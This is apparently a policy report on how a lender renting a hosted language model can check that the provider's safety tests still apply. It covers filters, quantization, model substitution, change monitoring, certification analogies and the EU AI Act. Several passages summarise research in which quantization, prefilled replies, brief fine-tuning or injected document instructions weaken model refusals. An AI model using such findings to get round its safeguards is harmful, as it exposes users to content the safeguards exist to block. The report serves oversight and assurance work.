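OpenAI sells its models directly, and Microsoft sells them through its Azure cloud. Azure applies default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have. They check both the user's text and the model's answer, and block requests that reach a set severity, medium by default, for hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. Microsoft's examples of medium-severity self-harm content include wishes or personal experiences concerning suicide. An applicant in debt who wrote such a message might get an error instead of a reply, even if the model had handled similar messages well in OpenAI's tests.

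Microsoft trained and tested the text filters for these categories in eight languages, including German and Chinese but not Korean or Polish. It tells customers to do their own testing. Customers can also reconfigure the filters, so two firms that use the same model on Azure may not get the same service.

Hosts also choose how precisely to store a model's weights. Rounding each weight to one of sixteen values, known as 4-bit quantization, makes a model about a quarter of its original size. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI publishes the precision of the models it hosts. For example, Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it doesn't disclose.

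Rounding a model to lower precision can change what it refuses. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared compressed copies of six small models with more precise versions. In nine cases, the copy's quality score stayed within two points or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A host that checked only quality would probably have approved all nine.

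Quantization can also make a model comply with fewer harmful requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave Llama-3.2-3B 400 prompts written to get around its safeguards. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%, though the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The model that changed in this test was Qwen2.5-3B, whose harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The 8-bit copies showed no significant shift, and neither did a different kind of 4-bit copy. A host would therefore need to disclose more than "4-bit", and Kaya concludes that somebody has to compare each copy with its original. The models in both studies are far smaller than the one a lender would probably rent,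 and neither study shows how large the effect would be in a model of that size.

How often customers get something other than what they expect depends on where they buy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the facts they can barely recall, tested 28 endpoints (the addresses that software calls) run by resellers, firms that sell access to other companies' models. Seven were inconsistent with the advertised model, and most of the mismatches were on premium Claude models. A lender that buys directly from a developer has less reason to worry about such mismatches.

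Retirement dates can also differ between platforms. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed the model until 10 September.

### Fixes, and what each leaves unproved

The simplest fix is a pinned snapshot. The developer gives one version of the model a permanent identifier, the system card gives results for that identifier, and the lender writes it into its software. Anthropic says that it does not update the weights behind an existing identifier, but that the surrounding infrastructure, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Pinning the weights therefore does not hold constant everything that a refusal test measures. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have the same weights but different safeguards.

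A content hash is stricter. It is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. Replicate identifies each version of an ordinary model this way, and a customer calls the model with its 64-character version ID. According to Replicate's *Model versions*, an author publishes a new version after retraining the model, fixing a bug or updating a dependency, so the identifier covers more than the weights. If a developer published the ID with its test results, a lender could call exactly that version. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest mechanism in their sample.

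Replicate's versioning has gaps. Replicate maintains more than a hundred "official" models, including Meta's Llama 3 70B. Customers call these models without specifying a version, and Replicate keeps them up to date. By default, it also deletes the inputs, outputs and logs of API calls after an hour, so a lender that wants to show next year which version scored an applicant has to save the record itself. The lender never has the model file, only an identifier, and has to trust that Replicate's server ran that version.

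Abraham and Bucknall argue that the missing link between tests and served models doesn't seem to come from a fundamental technical limitation, and they cite Replicate's hashes and Together AI's precision labels. Their argument holds for naming the tested snapshot, which would take one line in a system card. It is less convincing for confirming what a server runs, because customers have to take both companies' labels on trust. Cryptographic proofs can show that an answer came from a particular model, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that generating one takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chat with a loan applicant.

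Change notices are the third fix. Eight of the nine developers publish a change log, but only two explicitly flag changes that matter for safety. A notice also leaves the customer's main question unanswered. A lender could learn from DeepSeek's July entry that its model had changed, but not whether the model still refused to help with forged payslips. The absence of a notice is even less informative. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four hosts about changes they suspected, two didn't reply and two said they could not share details.

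The last fix is a rule for when to test again. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace legal terms such as "substantial modification", which rarely come with behavioural thresholds:

- A capability trigger applies when a change moves benchmark results or refusals past a set threshold, or gives the model a dangerous ability it lacked. The developer must then repeat the full evaluation.
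- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift past a calibrated threshold. The developer must then update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the developer modifies a part around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the router or the tools. The developer must then disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because the developer knows what it has modified. It also covers the infrastructure that pinning leaves out. The other two triggers need thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer only illustrative ones. Developers could also tune a model to the fixed prompts while its behaviour on other prompts changes.

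Setting a drift threshold is hard. In the test where Kaya supplied the first words of the reply, the harmless 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts while the overall rates barely moved, so a trigger that counted changed answers would raise false alarms. Counting failures is better, but it needs many trials. Suppose the lender finds 9 failures in 300 conversations in March and 16 in another 300 in June. The failure rate seems to have nearly doubled, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

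### Contracts that restrict testing

Running such tests may breach the developer's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere, which has the highest percentage score on the whole scorecard, explicitly prohibits it. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses against using the service to compete, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause of this kind, and press reports gave benchmarking as one of the concerns. Together AI, the only host that publishes its precision settings, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", which limits how customers may check those settings.

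The figure of six probably overstates the problem for a deployer. A lender that tests its own loan assistant isn't building a rival model, so a clause against competing products would be a weak reason to stop the testing. The restrictions matter more when the lender compares several models before choosing one, or wants to publish its results.

Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest and suggest that eligibility could depend on non-commercial intent. A lender checking its own product would fail that condition. Without a wider safe harbour, the lender has to negotiate permission to test, and small customers have little bargaining power.

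### What the lender can check today

If the lender rents a Claude model directly from Anthropic, it can match the identifier in its software to the one in Anthropic's documentation and check that the system card covers the released snapshot. It then has Anthropic's statement that the weights are the tested ones, which is more than most developers would provide. If the lender rents from a developer whose card names only a product family, it can ask in writing which snapshot produced the results. On Azure, it can also send a prompt that should trigger the filters, check for an error, and repeat the test in Korean and Polish.

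A deployer can also monitor for changes cheaply. Some APIs return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or word fragment. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" every hour, ask for one token of output, and compare the average log probabilities in one batch of replies with those in the next. In their experiments, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and at GPT-4.1's prices it would cost about 14 cents a year. They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with published weights. They flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but observed those for only 6.9 years combined. By the rule of three, that is still consistent with up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint a year.

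The method works only where the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so after an alarm the lender should rerun its own bias and refusal tests before concluding that anything is wrong. Where log probabilities aren't available, the lender can compare answers to a fixed set of prompts. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which identifies the models behind coding agents from their behaviour, treats a match as evidence about the host's claim, not proof of which weights are running.

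The lender still can't see which safety classifiers ran on a given day, or whether the router sent Korean applicants to a different configuration from French ones. But it can save the identifier and date with every loan decision, so that if the developer later admits to a change, the lender can work out which applicants it affected.

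## How other industries test a component once for many users

A lender that knows which model snapshot it rents still has to decide which of the developer's results apply to its assistant. Companies that make bank cards, cars and business software face the same decision about the parts they buy, and they handle it in similar ways. Whoever tests a part writes down its assumptions of use, which are the conditions under which the test result is valid. The company that builds on the part then has to show that its finished product meets those conditions.

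According to ECSO (2022), a European cybersecurity association, cloud systems, factory networks and cars have become so complex that the only practical way to certify them is to build them from certified components and reuse as much of the existing evidence as possible. This is the usual reason for testing a component once for many users. The most detailed rules for doing so come from computer security.

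### A certificate and its assumptions

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and chips. A laboratory examines the product, and a certification body, usually a government agency, checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

The evaluation starts from a security target, a document the product's developer typically sponsors. It identifies the product, lists the threats, and divides the work of countering them between the product and the environment it operates in. It also sets how closely the laboratory must examine the product, often as one of seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A product with a higher level has had more scrutiny but doesn't necessarily have more security features.

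The security target states assumptions about the product's surroundings. Examples in Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) are that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network and that users will not write down their passwords. The laboratory treats these assumptions as true without testing them, so the buyer has to make them true. In one example, an operating system is secure only if outsiders can reach it through FTP, a file transfer protocol, and no other way. The buyer can meet that condition by installing an evaluated firewall and configuring it to block all traffic except FTP.

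A developer could abuse this arrangement by assuming that threats which are hard to counter won't arise. The standard gives some protection against this by allowing assumptions only about the product's surroundings, not its own behaviour. Many product types also have a protection profile, a shared set of requirements. A security target that conforms strictly to a profile can't add an assumption that removes a threat the product itself is supposed to counter. For example, a firewall maker can't assume that nobody will attack the firewall.

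The protection is incomplete, though. If a third party's component can't be evaluated because the evidence is unavailable, the standard treats it as part of the product's operating environment, with a stated objective that it works as intended. A lender could have its loan assistant evaluated on those terms, and the certificate would cover the login page and the database but not the rented model.

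### Building a card on a certified chip

A smart card consists of a chip and the software on it, often made by different companies. One chip design can be used in payment cards, passports and the cards that record truck drivers' hours. Composite evaluation lets the laboratory that examines each card reuse the chip's evaluation results.

The laboratory that tested the chip writes a separate report for the next evaluator, because its full technical report usually contains trade secrets. The separate report gives the exact version and configuration of the chip, the attacks the laboratory tried, the results, and the weaknesses that the card's software has to compensate for. It must describe the attacks that call for extra countermeasures in enough detail for the next evaluator to reproduce them.

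The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), a set of rules that European certification bodies use, specifies which of the chip's documents each party receives. In the table, the sponsor commissions the card's evaluation and the integrator puts the software on the chip.

| Chip document | Sponsor | Integrator | Software developer | Card's laboratory | Card's certification body |
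|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User guidance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security target | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Special report for reuse | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open samples, on request | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Open samples are chips on which the laboratory can run whatever test software it chooses. Their closest counterpart in AI is the "helpful-only" model that Anthropic gave its biology testers.

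The card's laboratory reuses the chip's evaluation. It checks that the card contains the evaluated version of the chip and that the software follows the chip's guidance, for example by switching on a protective feature that the chip does not activate by itself. If the software departs from the guidance, the software's developer has to explain why the card is still secure. The laboratory then tests and attacks the finished card, and the resulting certificate covers the whole card.

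Common Criteria also has a route for products whose parts each have their own certificate, in which the laboratory mainly examines how the parts interact. This route can show resistance only to attackers of "enhanced-basic" ability, the standard's term for a fairly modest level. Composite evaluation, which tests the finished product and draws on the chip's evidence, has no such limit. So even for chips, it can provide more assurance than two separate certificates.

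To reuse the special report, the card's laboratory must submit its full attack results within 18 months of the report's date. A chip report dated 1 March 2025, for example, could support a card only if the laboratory submitted its results by 1 September 2026. When one certified product sits on another, as with a passport application on a certified operating system on a certified chip, the oldest report sets the deadline. If attack methods change sharply, the certification body can demand a reassessment of the chip before the 18 months are over.

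A laboratory that finds a weakness in the chip while testing a card must also tell the body that certified the chip, under SOGIS's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2015), a European template for the special report. No comparable duty exists in AI, so a lender that discovers its rented model leaks data can keep quiet, leaving the model's other customers unaware.

### Why governments narrowed automatic recognition

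Governments agreed to recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates in an arrangement first ratified in 1999, which had 36 participants by August 2025. It covers only the security of IT products, so it is much narrower than the trade treaties that recognise foreign tests of machinery or medicines. Participants originally accepted certificates up to Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4).

The 2014 revision lowered the general limit to EAL2. Certificates up to EAL4 still qualify if the evaluation followed a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together for one type of product. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, the aim was to raise the security of certified products without raising costs or delaying their release, and to make results comparable and reproducible.

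Governments could raise security by accepting less from each other because an assurance level describes how closely the laboratory examined a product, while the security target determines what it examined. Two firewalls could both hold EAL4 certificates even though one security target included attacks from inside the network and the other assumed they would not happen. The revision still allowed governments to accept more from each other wherever they had first agreed what to test.

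When the arrangement's management committee announced the plan, it reported that two nations objected to the EAL2 limit (CCRA, 2012). The evaluation laboratory atsec (2012) pointed out that a product might lack a collaborative profile simply because it was new, so the limit would penalise innovation. Government buyers of such a product would get mutual recognition only up to EAL2, which the standard describes as "a low to moderate level of independently assured security". As a seller of evaluations, atsec has an interest in higher levels, but its argument doesn't depend on that. The first collaborative profiles, for drive encryption and network devices, came out in February 2015.

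The same problem would be worse for AI, where developers add abilities faster than committees write requirements. Even with profiles, a certificate describes a product only at one moment. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, saying that evaluating individual products mattered less and less compared with things like design and quick responses to threats, but it still accepts certificates issued elsewhere. Since 2019, certificates have moved to an archive list five years after issue.

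### Cars and cloud services

Carmakers buy many parts that were developed without the supplier knowing which car would use them. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a plausible use, derives safety requirements from it, builds the part to meet them and documents the assumptions. The carmaker then checks those assumptions against its actual design.

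Suppose a chip supplier assumes that a separate circuit will put the brakes into a safe state within 100 milliseconds if the chip freezes. A carmaker whose circuit takes 200 milliseconds finds the mismatch on paper, before anyone drives the car. To rely on the supplier's safety case, it has to speed up the circuit, have the supplier change the chip, or show that the longer delay is safe in this car.

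SOC 2 reports serve a similar purpose for services. An independent accountant examines a service company, such as a cloud host, against criteria for security and related matters. The report lists "complementary user entity controls", which the customer must carry out for the service's own controls to work. For example, a host may promise to close accounts promptly when a customer's employee leaves, but it can do so only if the customer reports the departure. The accountant tests only the host's part of this procedure, and the customer is responsible for the rest.

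A SOC 2 report on an AI developer would typically cover matters such as who can access customer data, so a lender should not mistake it for evidence about the model's answers. The report also cannot make a customer act on the list, and a customer that files the report unread is in the same position as a lender that does the same with a system card.

### What AI documentation leaves out

System cards already contain much of what a chip's laboratory would pass on, including the attacks testers tried and how often they worked. Their largest omission is the conditions under which each result holds. A report in the style of composite evaluation would list instructions like claude.ai's as a condition of Anthropic's 94% result on self-harm conversations, and give 60% as the result for deployers who leave them out.

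System cards are also public, so a developer has reason to omit details that would help attackers or competitors. The chip industry avoids this problem by sending the sensitive report to a laboratory and its certification body. Large banks could similarly pay a laboratory to read a developer's confidential results, but a small lender would probably need to share a laboratory with others.

The 18-month limit would be far too long for AI, because DeepSeek served ten successive releases under one name in about 19 months. An expiry rule for AI would have to depend on model changes and new attacks, with a calendar limit only as a backstop.

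Documentation is often thinner for models whose weights anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Of these, 498 had a model card, a page describing the model, and 376 had safety-specific fields. The search for safety content used keywords and probably overcounted. For example, it put 256 models in the category for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, whose keywords include any word beginning with "capabilit". Popular models were no better documented than others. Safety sections often warned that a model might produce harmful content but did not describe how anyone had tested it or what had gone wrong.

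Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for these models. It would record which other models shaped a given model, what safety training it received, and how it responds to direct requests, role-play and attacks spread over several turns. Developers would also tick boxes to mark gaps in testing, such as languages or tool use. A notice at the end would limit the card to one specific release. Safety properties do not pass automatically to derivatives, and anyone who fine-tunes or merges the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations.

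That notice is the open-weight counterpart of the chip's certified configuration, and it is consistent with the fine-tuning experiments. The rest of the proposal helps a deployer less. Numerical safety results are optional because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more important. The boxes in the card's "deployment assumptions" section cover things the developer expects to go uncontrolled, such as downstream fine-tuning and the absence of monitoring. A chip's assumptions are conditions for the buyer to meet, whereas these are mostly warnings that nobody can enforce any conditions. The template also excludes hosted models like the lender's because the provider keeps control of them, even though that control would make real conditions enforceable.

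### Three assumptions for the loan assistant

A developer could write usable conditions for the lender's model now. The table gives a draft.

| Assumption of use | Result that depends on it | How the lender checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The software calls the tested snapshot, without fine-tuning, and keeps the developer's safety instructions in the system prompt. | Refusals and conduct with users in distress | Compare the identifier and the live prompt with the approved ones at every software release |
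| Applicants talk to the model only in the seven languages of the refusal tests. | Refusal rate by language | Run a language detector that sends other messages to staff, and sample its mistakes each month |
| Documents in the prompt are product terms or the applicant's own papers, and the model can't search the web. | Refusal rate with documents in the prompt | Review the library whenever someone adds a document, and inspect the list of tools |

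The third assumption needs a new test if the developer tested only questions without documents. Harmless documents can weaken refusals too, so those results don't cover prompts that contain them. The developer would first have to repeat its refusal tests with ordinary business documents in the prompt.

An assumption can be useful even if it doesn't hold perfectly. Suppose a fifth of conversations are in Polish, a language the system wasn't tested in. A language detector that catches 98% of them cuts the most they could add to the overall failure rate from 20 percentage points to 0.4. However, applicants who write in Polish then have to wait for a member of staff.

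Some assumptions would be useless. "The customer will use the model responsibly" gives a lender nothing to check. "Applicants will upload only honest documents" assumes away the threat of hidden instructions in a payslip, which the prompt-injection tests measure, so the Common Criteria rule on added assumptions would forbid it. No assumption in the table concerns bias in scoring, because the developer has no result on bias that a condition could preserve.

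### How far the analogy goes

Composite evaluation works for chips partly because chips and software form separate layers. The method assumes that the chip is independent of the software, that the software doesn't modify the chip, and that the software uses the chip but the chip doesn't use the software. A lender that fine-tunes its model violates the second assumption. A lender that gives the model tools violates the third, because the model then calls the lender's software.

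Even without tools or fine-tuning, the layers are not very separate. The lender's instructions, the retrieved documents and the applicant's messages all enter the same network as text, and the retrieval and agent experiments showed that each can change how the model treats the others. A loan assistant looks more like two other ways of combining components that Common Criteria describes. In the first, components use each other's functions. In the second, a part sits inside a larger product with little separation, so each can influence the other through unintended channels. The standard provides no specific evaluation technique for either.

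A model's uses are also open-ended, since applicants can type anything, while a payment card accepts a limited set of commands. ISO 26262 suppliers can develop a brake controller without knowing their customers, but they know roughly what it is for. A list of assumptions can also include only factors that someone already knows to matter. Before researchers tested the effect of harmless Wikipedia documents, a developer would have had little reason to write a condition about them.

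These objections show that the developer's result can't be treated as a guarantee. They are weaker objections to stating conditions, because the conditions in the table concern the lender's own software. The lender chooses the model snapshot, documents and tools, and it can inspect all of them without predicting what applicants will type. The chip industry doesn't trust layers completely either, so its laboratories attack the finished card, and the lender would likewise test the finished assistant. The chip industry also has to deal with newly discovered factors, in the form of new attacks, and a developer could respond as chip certifiers do, by reassessing the model and reissuing the conditions.

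Fewer deployers can meet narrower conditions. A travel assistant that searches the web in thirty languages would violate the second and third assumptions above, so its builder would have to test those uses itself or ask the developer to.

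## What the EU AI Act passes to deployers and what it leaves them to do

The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages, requires a developer that offers a model to other businesses to document it for them. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but those of a lender that uses a model for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, to that date from 2 August 2026. Until then, the developer must supply documents that the lender has no duty under the Act to use.

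### Which roles the lender holds

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks), or has someone develop one, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority". Some firms hold several roles at once.

| Role under the Act | Who holds it in the example | Main duties | Start |
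|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose AI model | The upstream developer | Document the model; for the most powerful models, also evaluate it and reduce its risks | August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk AI system, and downstream provider | The lender, which built the assistant on the model | Manage risks, test the system, assess its conformity | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer of a high-risk AI system | The lender, which uses the assistant on applicants | Oversee and monitor it, assess its impact on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |

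A firm that builds a system only for its own use puts it into service, so the lender is a provider even though it sells no software. If it had bought the assistant from a software company, that company would be the provider and the lender only the deployer. The high-risk rules apply because the assistant scores people. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that denies someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use. Almost none of these duties would apply if the assistant only explained loan terms.

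As a provider, the lender must test the assistant before launch against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to the assistant's purpose. It must also carry out its own conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need a notified body, an independent assessor approved by an EU government, so Article 39, on assessors in other countries, does not help the lender. The lender can put the developer's results in the file, but it must itself sign the declaration that the assistant complies.

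### Safety results that stop at the regulator

Article 53 requires the developer to prepare two sets of documents. The first follows Annex XI, and the developer gives it on request to the AI Office (the Commission's unit for AI) and the national regulators. The second follows Annex XII and goes to downstream providers.

| Information | Annex XI file, for authorities | Annex XII file, for downstream providers |
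|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, use policy, architecture, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Data for training, testing and validation | Yes, in more detail | Type, provenance and curation |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Yes | No |
| Results of evaluations | Yes | No |
| Evaluation criteria, metrics and red-teaming | For models with systemic risk | No |

The Act classes the most powerful models as having systemic risk, and presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* confirms that developers include evaluation results in the file for the authorities for every general-purpose model, though developers of some open-source models are exempt.

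The list in the European Commission's edition of *Annex XII* does not include safety results. The closest item is information on the data used for training, testing and validation. A developer could satisfy it by saying it tested the model on public benchmarks and its own prompts, without giving any scores.

The omission is odd because the Act does require providers of high-risk systems to pass results on to deployers. Their instructions to deployers must include the accuracy they measured, the foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. If the lender bought its assistant from a software house, it would be entitled to those figures. But the software house would not be entitled to equivalent figures from the model's developer, so it would have to measure them itself or negotiate for them.

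A lender could reply that Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires the documents to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to help them meet their own duties. Recital 101 explains the duty in similar terms. A model that fails eight times as often in other languages as in English certainly has a limitation, and it is hard to see how a customer could understand it without the numbers. The lender's reading of Article 53 seems better, but it is a weak basis for demanding any particular test result. A developer could answer that a sentence such as "performance is lower in some languages" describes the limitation well enough, and the duty also leaves room for trade secrets.

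The lender can now put that argument to a regulator. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a firm that builds on a model can report a developer it believes has broken these rules. The firm must give its name and explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider. A lender that only bought a finished assistant doesn't qualify.

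When the lender's national supervisor examines the loan assistant, it can ask the developer for the Annex XI file and read evaluation results that the lender has no right to see.

### What the Code of Practice makes public

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. Experts drafted it for the Commission, and the final version appeared in July 2025. Its transparency chapter contains a standard documentation form, which first appeared in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories give downstream providers the parts of the documentation meant for them. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation but does not require it.

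Under the safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model for the AI Office. If needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, they also publish summaries of both, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results. They may leave out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Even a generous summary would contain little about lending, because the four risks that every signatory must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code also assigns responsibility only within the developer's own organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one of the Code's commitments, lists the four responsibilities as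 oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance of risk.

A developer's signature on the Code does not give the lender any legal protection either. The Omnibus says codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. If following the Code doesn't create a presumption that the developer complies, it can hardly create one for the developer's customers.

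### When a firm becomes the provider of someone else's system

Under the European Commission's current edition of *Article 25*, a firm becomes the provider of a system it did not build if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, another lender might use a subscription office chatbot to draft letters for a year and then begin to score applicants with it. That lender would become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the testing duties in the table, and the chatbot's vendor would no longer be its provider.

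The vendor must then help the new provider, and the Omnibus has made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the vendor must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a company to hand over its safety findings. But the duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, and a cautious vendor has good reason to include one.

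The lender in the main example builds on a rented model and doesn't take over anyone's system, so it can't use those rules. It has to rely on another paragraph of Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to the supplies this covers.

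That paragraph is probably the lender's best tool, since it ties the contract to a purpose, full compliance, which a standard set of API terms may not serve. The lender could ask for the same things that the chatbot's vendor would owe, and add the ones its own tests depend on:

- the identifier of the tested snapshot, and notice before it changes
- failure counts by language and risk category
- refusal results with ordinary business documents in the prompt
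- permission to test the finished assistant, whatever the general terms say about benchmarking

A developer may not agree, however. The paragraph doesn't specify what happens if the parties can't settle on terms, and a small lender can't credibly threaten to leave. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would help small customers most. The rule also works poorly for open-weight models. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools but not suppliers of free and open-source general-purpose models, so a lender that downloads such a model apparently still needs a written agreement with a developer that may not know the lender exists.

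### When the model changes under the lender

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the lender makes one, it must assess the assistant again. It is unclear whether a new model snapshot counts, particularly when the developer redirects an alias and the lender has done nothing. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office was still developing guidelines on this in June 2026. The lender can reduce the uncertainty by including model updates in its first assessment, along with the tests it will rerun after each one. It can't plan for an update it never hears about, so it has a legal as well as a technical reason to pin the snapshot.

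Model changes also matter for a lender that launches early. High-risk systems already in service before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the new rules until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model if the design stays the same. A lender could therefore avoid the conformity assessment for a time by launching its assistant in November 2027. But developers retire hosted models, sometimes within a couple of years. If replacing the model is a significant change, the exemption would end at the first replacement. If it isn't, the lender could keep the exemption for years while running a model that nobody had assessed for lending.

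### A compute threshold for modified models

Fine-tuning can also make the lender the provider of a new model, and not just of a system. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't find out how much that was and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

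An ordinary lender would not come close. Suppose it fine-tunes a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 past chats of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and goes through them three times. That is 150 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10⁸ = 9 × 10²⁰ operations,

about 3,700 times below the threshold.

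The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its safety has changed. In the experiments that Toh and Jain collected, about a hundred examples were enough to seriously damage a model's safeguards. The computing threshold is easier to defend as a limit on paperwork, because a lower one would turn thousands of small firms into model providers, each with its own documentation to maintain. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, even a firm above the threshold has duties only for its modification, such as adding details of the new training data to the original documents.

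The threshold matters little to the lender, which must test the assistant anyway as the provider of a high-risk system. The gap is in ordinary products, such as a shop's customer-service chat. A shop that fine-tunes a model for this use is below the threshold and outside the high-risk rules, so the Act doesn't require either the shop or the original developer to check whether the tuned model still refuses the requests the original refused.

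### Duties that no upstream test can discharge

The deployer's everyday duties in the European Commission's edition of *Article 26* include following the system's instructions for use, assigning competent people to oversee it, monitoring how it operates and telling applicants that the lender is using it on them. To the extent that the lender controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, which polices AI products.

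Even perfect testing by the developer wouldn't fulfil any of these duties, because they concern things that don't exist when it runs its tests. The developer can't know whether the loan officer who reviews rejections reads Korean, or whether applicants will photograph their payslips in poor light. The lender must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months, so it shouldn't leave the only copy with a host that soon deletes its records, as Replicate does by default.

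Financial institutions that comply with EU rules on internal governance are treated as having fulfilled the monitoring duty. This deemed compliance depends on the institution's own conduct under another law, not on a developer's tests. It also seems to cover only monitoring, so the institution would still have to suspend a risky system and report serious incidents.

The Act requires deployers to use the provider's information in some assessments that they must still carry out themselves. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many deployers to do a data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks of processing personal data. They must draw on the provider's instructions for this assessment. Article 27 of the Act also requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, and they must take the provider's information into account when they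 identify the risks.

Bias testing stays with the lender for a different reason. Checking whether the assistant treats ethnic groups alike may require data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets providers and deployers process such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic data, isn't enough. Nobody else may receive or access the data, so the lender can't send its applicants' ethnicity to the developer and ask for a bias report. It can run the applications through the assistant as usual, keep the ethnicity labels on its own computers, and compare the scores there. For a firm that is only a deployer, Article 4a allows this testing but doesn't require it. The lender is also a provider and has a separate duty to examine its data for possible bias.

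### When an earlier impact assessment will do

Article 27 contains the Act's only express permission for a deployer to rely on someone else's assessment. Before first using certain high-risk systems, a deployer must assess their impact on fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. This duty applies mainly to public bodies and private firms that provide public services, but also to deployers that use AI to score creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A lender that scores applicants with AI must therefore do the assessment and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

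The second paragraph of *Article 27*, in the European Commission's edition, lets a deployer rely "in similar cases" on existing fundamental rights assessments or on impact assessments by the provider of the high-risk system. The lender is itself the provider, so it can reuse its own earlier work. A system card is an evaluation of a general-purpose model by a company that isn't the system's provider, so on a natural reading the paragraph doesn't cover it. The permission would be more useful to a lender that bought its assistant from a software company with a good assessment.

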